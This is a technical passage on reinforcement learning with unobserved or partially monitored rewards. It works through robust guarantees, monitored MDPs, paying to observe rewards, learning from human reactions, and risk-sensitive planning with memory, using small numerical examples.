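These gains disappear if the reward set also contains every weighted average of $r_1$ and $r_2$. Grand-Clément proves that, for any convex and compact reward set, seeing the rewards doesn't improve the worst-case guarantee at all. Let $g$ be the best guarantee of a stationary policy, $g^{+}$ the best guarantee of a policy that may also use past rewards, and $V^*(r)$ the best achievable return under $r$. The argument is

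$$g\;\le\;g^{+}\;\le\;\min_{r\in\mathcal R}V^*(r)\;=\;g.$$

The first inequality holds because an agent can always ignore the rewards it sees. The second holds because an agent that learns $r$ before choosing its policy can't do worse than one that chooses first. The equality is the earlier max-min result for convex and compact reward sets.

In the two-action problem, the adversary can choose the average reward function, under which both actions pay 1/2. There is then nothing to learn, and every policy earns 5. To see what happens elsewhere in the set, let the first action pay $\lambda$ and the second $1-\lambda$. The learner now keeps its first action if it paid at least 1/2 and otherwise switches, and its return is

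$$0.5+9\max\{\lambda,\,1-\lambda\}.$$

This is 9.5 at either end of the range and 5 in the middle. When the agent can't see rewards, each policy's worst case is at one of the ends, so adding the averages to the original set doesn't make it worse. But the learner's worst case is in the middle, where the original set had no member.

As in the earlier crossroads example, learning can be useful even when it doesn't improve the guarantee. The learner earns more than the coin-tosser for every $\lambda$ except 1/2. The averaged models may also be impossible. For example, if a drug either works or doesn't, a model in which it half works doesn't describe any patient.

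### Why a belief is different

For a planner that maximises mean reward without seeing rewards, a 50% chance each of $r_1$ and $r_2$ is equivalent to certainty that both actions give a reward of 1/2. An agent that sees rewards must distinguish these cases. The true reward function is either $r_1$ or $r_2$, so one observation shows which, and the agent's average total reward is 9.5 instead of 5.

The adversary in Grand-Clément's theorem picks one reward function from the set and can therefore pick the uninformative one. A belief fixes how likely that function is. Suppose the planner considers every value of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 equally likely:

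| Criterion | Best score without seeing rewards | Learner's score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 7.25 |
| CVaR over the worst 20% of the belief | 5 | 5.45 |
| Worst case | 5 | 5 |

The larger of $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$ averages 0.75, which gives 0.5 + 9 × 0.75 = 7.25. In the worst 20% of the belief, $\lambda$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the larger reward averages only 0.55. A more cautious criterion makes learning less valuable because it puts more weight on cases where the two actions give nearly the same reward.

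### Paying to see a reward

In active reinforcement learning, as Kazemipour and colleagues describe it, an agent can always see a reward by giving up some of its return. In the two-action problem with only $r_1$ and $r_2$, one look is enough, so a learner that gives up $c$ to look guarantees $9.5-c$. Looking is worthwhile for any $c$ up to 4.5.

Now suppose that each payment reveals the reward only with probability $\rho$. The agent tosses a coin for its action and pays at every step until a reward appears. From then on it takes the right action and stops paying. Its expected return $V$ satisfies

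$$V=0.5-c+0.9\,\big[10\rho+(1-\rho)V\big],\qquad\text{so}\qquad V=\frac{0.5-c+9\rho}{0.1+0.9\rho}.$$

At a price of 0.2, this is 9.3 if every payment works, 8.7 if half of them do and 5.2 if one in twenty does. Paying is better than tossing a coin forever as long as $c<4.5\rho$. For this policy, the agent only has to remember whether it has seen a reward yet and, if so, which action was right.

Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, introduced the monitored MDP, which covers such cases and more complicated ones. It combines two MDPs, one for the environment and one for the monitor. At each step:

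1. The agent sees the state of both and chooses an action for each. The monitor's state might be "sensor on", and an action might be "ask to be watched".
2. The environment produces a reward $r^{e}$, which counts whether or not the agent sees it.
3. The monitor shows the agent either a proxy for $r^{e}$ or a symbol meaning "no reward observed". Most later work assumes that the proxy, when it appears, is the true reward.
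4. The monitor also produces its own reward $r^{m}$, which the agent always sees. It is negative if monitoring has a cost.

The agent maximises the expected discounted sum of $r^{e}+r^{m}$. Parisi and colleagues illustrate the model with a household robot that gets feedback from its owner and from sensors. The robot shouldn't take missing feedback to mean that all actions are equally good. It also gains nothing by breaking a sensor that reports its mistakes, since the mistakes still count towards the sum.

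A monitored MDP is *solvable* if one policy is optimal for every reward function that the agent can't rule out by observation. The agent can then learn to do as well as if it had always seen its rewards, but it may first have to take actions that look wasteful. *Beyond Optimism* describes an agent that can collect a small or a large coin, each of which ends the task. It sees a coin's reward only after pressing a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent assumes that both unseen rewards are as high as possible and takes the small coin, which is nearer. It never presses the button, because pressing seems to bring a penalty and no benefit. The paper's exploration method avoids this failure and provably converges to an optimal policy, provided that the agent can observe every reward under some circumstances.

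### Learning under a monitor

In these learning problems, the agent's memory usually takes the form of a table or a neural network of estimated rewards. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* tested whether such estimates help the plant-watering robot when it can ask to be watched, at a price of 0.2 per step. Watering a dry plant earned 1 and watering a wet one lost 1. The experiment compared three ways of handling rewards that the robot didn't see:

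| Treatment of unseen rewards | What the robot learned to do |
|---|---|
| Predict them with a network trained on the rewards it saw | Stopped asking early in training and came close to the best possible return |
| Count them as zero | Asked to be watched all the time |
| Discard those steps | Asked whenever it watered a plant |

If unseen rewards count as zero, watering a dry plant appears to earn 0.8 when someone is watching and nothing otherwise. The robot then gives up reward to be watched, although it has nothing left to learn. A network lets the robot use what it learned from earlier rewards without seeing them again. The task has about $4.4\times10^{21}$ states, too many for a table.

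The prediction must also be accurate where rewards are not monitored. In the earlier half-room tests without cacti, the prediction error was about the same in the unmonitored half as in the monitored half, but when cacti were present it was two billion times as large. The ratio is so large partly because the network had learned the observed rewards almost perfectly.

The pessimism that led Kazemipour and colleagues' agent to choose the gold over the unknown path is a worst case over a rectangular set, so an ordinary MDP is enough to find the best policy. To separate permanently hidden rewards from those that are just hard to observe, their algorithm alternates between two kinds of episode:

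- In an *optimise* episode, it plans with pessimistic values for the rewards it has never seen.
- In an *observe* episode, it plans as though the goal were to see new rewards. After $n$ failed attempts to see one, it uses $1-e^{-\beta/n}$ as an upper estimate of the chance that the next attempt succeeds, where $\beta$ sets the level of confidence. With $\beta=5$, this estimate is 0.39 after 10 failures and 0.05 after 100.

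In their experiments, the number of observe episodes grows only with the logarithm of the total number of episodes, so the agent never stops trying to observe a hidden reward but spends a shrinking share of its time doing so. They prove that, with high probability, a suitably tuned version falls noticeably short of the best guarantee on only a bounded number of steps. The bound is proportional to $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is now the smallest non-zero chance of observing a reward, so an agent that sees rewards half as often may need twice as long. They also show, in a simpler setting, that this dependence is essentially unavoidable.

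The algorithm outperformed the best earlier method in 43 of 48 test problems and matched it in the other five. In one grid task, a monitor that the agent could switch on showed rewards only 5% of the time, and some cells never showed them. The new algorithm learned to avoid those cells, while the earlier one kept visiting them. Some of that difference comes from the starting values. Kazemipour and colleagues note that the older method also converges to the right policy if it starts with pessimistic estimates instead of random ones. The task also favoured pessimism because the hidden cells had the lowest possible reward, −10. If they had been harmless, a policy that avoided them would have taken longer routes unnecessarily.

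### Reactions that carry information

An agent may never see a reward and still learn about it from the states. People react to what a robot does, and a patient's mood at the second visit may reveal how much the side effects matter to them. If the transition probabilities depend on $r$ in this way, the odds between two reward functions change with the history:

$$\frac{\Pr(h_t\mid\pi,r_1)}{\Pr(h_t\mid\pi,r_2)}=\prod_{k=0}^{t-1}\frac{P(s_{k+1}\mid s_k,a_k,r_1)}{P(s_{k+1}\mid s_k,a_k,r_2)}.$$

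The policy's probabilities still cancel, but each state now multiplies the odds of $r_1$ against $r_2$ by the ratio of its probability under $r_1$ to its probability under $r_2$. Formally, this is a case of joint uncertainty about rewards and transitions.

Suppose that in the two-action problem the agent sees no rewards, but a person watches its first step. The person looks pleased with probability 0.8 if the agent took the right action and 0.2 if it took the wrong one. The agent can still see the person's expression when it chooses its action at the second step, and then the person leaves. If the agent started at even odds, took the first of the two actions and saw a pleased face, its belief in $r_1$ is now 0.8.

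An agent with memory can toss a coin to choose its first action, then repeat that action forever if the person looked pleased and switch if not. It chooses correctly with probability 0.8 at every later step, so it guarantees an expected total of 0.5 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.7. A Markovian policy can use the person's expression only while it is visible. From the third step on, the state is the same whether or not the person looked pleased.

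| What the agent sees after its first action | Best guarantee with memory | Best guarantee of a Markovian policy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 |
| A reaction that is right 80% of the time | 7.7 | 5.27 |
| A reaction that is always right | 9.5 | 5.45 |

A person's reaction, if perfectly reliable, is as useful as seeing the reward itself. A planner who treats rewards as unobserved because the agent receives no number may therefore give up a lot. But reactions can mislead an agent whose model of the person is wrong. If someone looks displeased because of bad news, an agent that attributes this to its own action will switch from the right action to a wrong one and stay there.

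Some reactions come long after the action that caused them. In an example from Parisi and colleagues, the robot spills water while its owner is out, and the owner later comes home to a wet floor. They point out that calling this a delayed reward requires either a reward that depends on the past or a much more detailed state. If the state recorded every spill, Markovian policies would be sufficient again, but only because the state would then contain the relevant history.

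### When one trajectory is what matters

As the example of the driver with two villages showed, memory can also help when the history gives no evidence about the rewards. For an example with possible losses, let an unknown number $\theta$ be 1 or −1 with equal probability. In the first step, the agent randomly receives either $+\theta$ or $-\theta$, with equal probability. It sees which of the two it received, but not the value of $\theta$. Either way, it then reaches the same state, where it chooses between $+\theta$ and $-\theta$.

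An agent that remembers the first sign can choose the opposite one, which makes its total exactly 0. Remembering the sign helps even though it gives no information about $\theta$, since both signs are equally common under either value. A Markovian policy chooses the second sign without regard to the first, so the two agree half the time. When they agree, the total is $2\theta$ or $-2\theta$, and is equally likely to be 2 or −2.

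| Total reward | Opposite sign, with memory | Any Markovian policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| −2 | 0 | 1/4 |

If the Markovian policy chooses by tossing a coin, both agents have an expected return of 0 for either value of $\theta$, so every criterion based on expected returns scores them equally. The average over the worst quarter of *realised* returns, however, is 0 with memory and −2 without it. This difference matters to someone who will face the decision only once and so can't offset a bad outcome with good ones.

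If there are finitely many possible reward functions and the criterion is CVaR of the realised return, the agent can replace its full history with the state, the time step and the total reward so far under each function. In this example, the totals after a plus sign are 1 if $\theta=1$ and −1 if $\theta=-1$. The agent's belief about $\theta$ never changes, so it needs the totals only to see which future rewards would offset past ones.

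With one known reward function, the agent needs to remember only a single running total. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, use a standard version of this idea. CVaR compares each total reward with a cut-off, so the agent starts with the cut-off as a budget and subtracts each reward it earns, leaving the amount it still needs. Suppose the last decision is between a certain reward of 1 and a gamble that yields 6 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. An agent that needs 1 should take the certain reward, which leaves no shortfall. An agent in the same state that needs 6 should gamble, because its expected shortfall is then 4.2 instead of 5. Once the budget is part of the state, some deterministic Markovian policy is optimal.

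Ni and Lai's agent doesn't see its rewards, so it can't subtract them from its budget directly. After each episode, a person compares the agent's trajectory with a fixed reference trajectory, and an adversary may reverse up to $C$ of these answers over $K$ episodes. The agent uses the answers so far to build a set of plausible reward functions. It then chooses the reward function and policy that together give the highest CVaR, and uses that function to update its budget during the next episode. Memory therefore improves the reward estimate between episodes, but only keeps track of the budget within an episode, when no new answers arrive.

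The method gives less weight to comparisons about which the current estimate is very uncertain, and it sets each weight before it sees the answer. This limits the damage that a reversed answer can do. With known transitions, Ni and Lai bound the total shortfall from the best CVaR over all episodes by an expression of order

$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}}+\frac{dC}{\kappa\alpha},$$

up to logarithmic factors and smaller terms. Here $d$ is the number of reward features, $\alpha$ is the fraction of worst trajectories that count, and $\kappa$ measures how strongly the answers depend on differences in reward. If $\alpha$ falls from 1 to 0.05, the first term grows by a factor of about 4.5 and the second by a factor of 20, so a cautious objective is especially sensitive to false answers. In experiments with four kinds of attack, the weighting consistently reduced the total shortfall compared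 with the same method without weights.

This approach plans for the most favourable plausible reward function, so it doesn't protect the agent against the remaining reward uncertainty. This encourages exploration, which makes sense if the agent has many episodes in which to correct itself. An agent with only one attempt would need a criterion that covers both the unknown rewards and the randomness of the trajectory, and would have to keep a separate running total of reward for each candidate reward function.

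### Chance events in place of a coin

A policy that may not randomise can sometimes use past events instead. In the earlier map, chance leads the agent to L or R with equal probability, both lead to *m*, and the reward function determines whether *a* or *b* gives a reward of 1 there. A deterministic Markovian policy always takes the same action at *m*, so it guarantees only 0. The deterministic policy "*a* after L, *b* after R" guarantees an expected return of 1/2, as much as any randomised policy can guarantee. Remembering L or R helps only because chance chose between them, since the choice carries no information about the rewards.

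If L has probability 0.6, the coin is biased and the guarantee falls to 0.4. More forks can reduce the bias. If the agent passes through two such forks before reaching *m*, it can take *a* when both led the same way and *b* otherwise. These cases have probabilities 0.52 and 0.48, so the guarantee rises to 0.48. With three forks, the best split of the possible histories between *a* and *b* guarantees 0.496.

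In the original two-visit problem, the doctor has no such event to use. The patient always arrives fit and a deterministic policy fixes the first dose, so the doctor can predict everything about the first visit. Now suppose the clinic assigns the patient at random to one of three rooms for the first visit, and the room affects neither health nor rewards. The doctor gives a reduced first dose. At the second visit, a frail patient gets the reduced dose, and a fit patient gets the full dose unless the first visit was in the third room. This gives a fit patient the full dose with probability 2/3 and guarantees 3.2, the same as the best randomised policy. No deterministic policy guarantees more than 2.9 without remembering the room. With two equally likely rooms instead of three, the best guarantee with memory would be 3.05, because the doctor couldn't produce the right proportions.

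A deterministic policy with memory can never beat the best randomised Markovian policy on expected returns, because some randomised Markovian policy has the same visit frequencies. Its guarantee also requires the reward function to be independent of the chance event, since an adversary who could choose $r$ after seeing the room would know the second dose in advance.

Whether this substitute is acceptable depends on the reason for forbidding randomisation. It may satisfy a hospital that wants to check every decision against the patient's record, because anyone who knows the room can work out the dose. But if the hospital objects to treating two equally fit patients differently for no medical reason, it will object to choosing doses by room as much as by coin toss.
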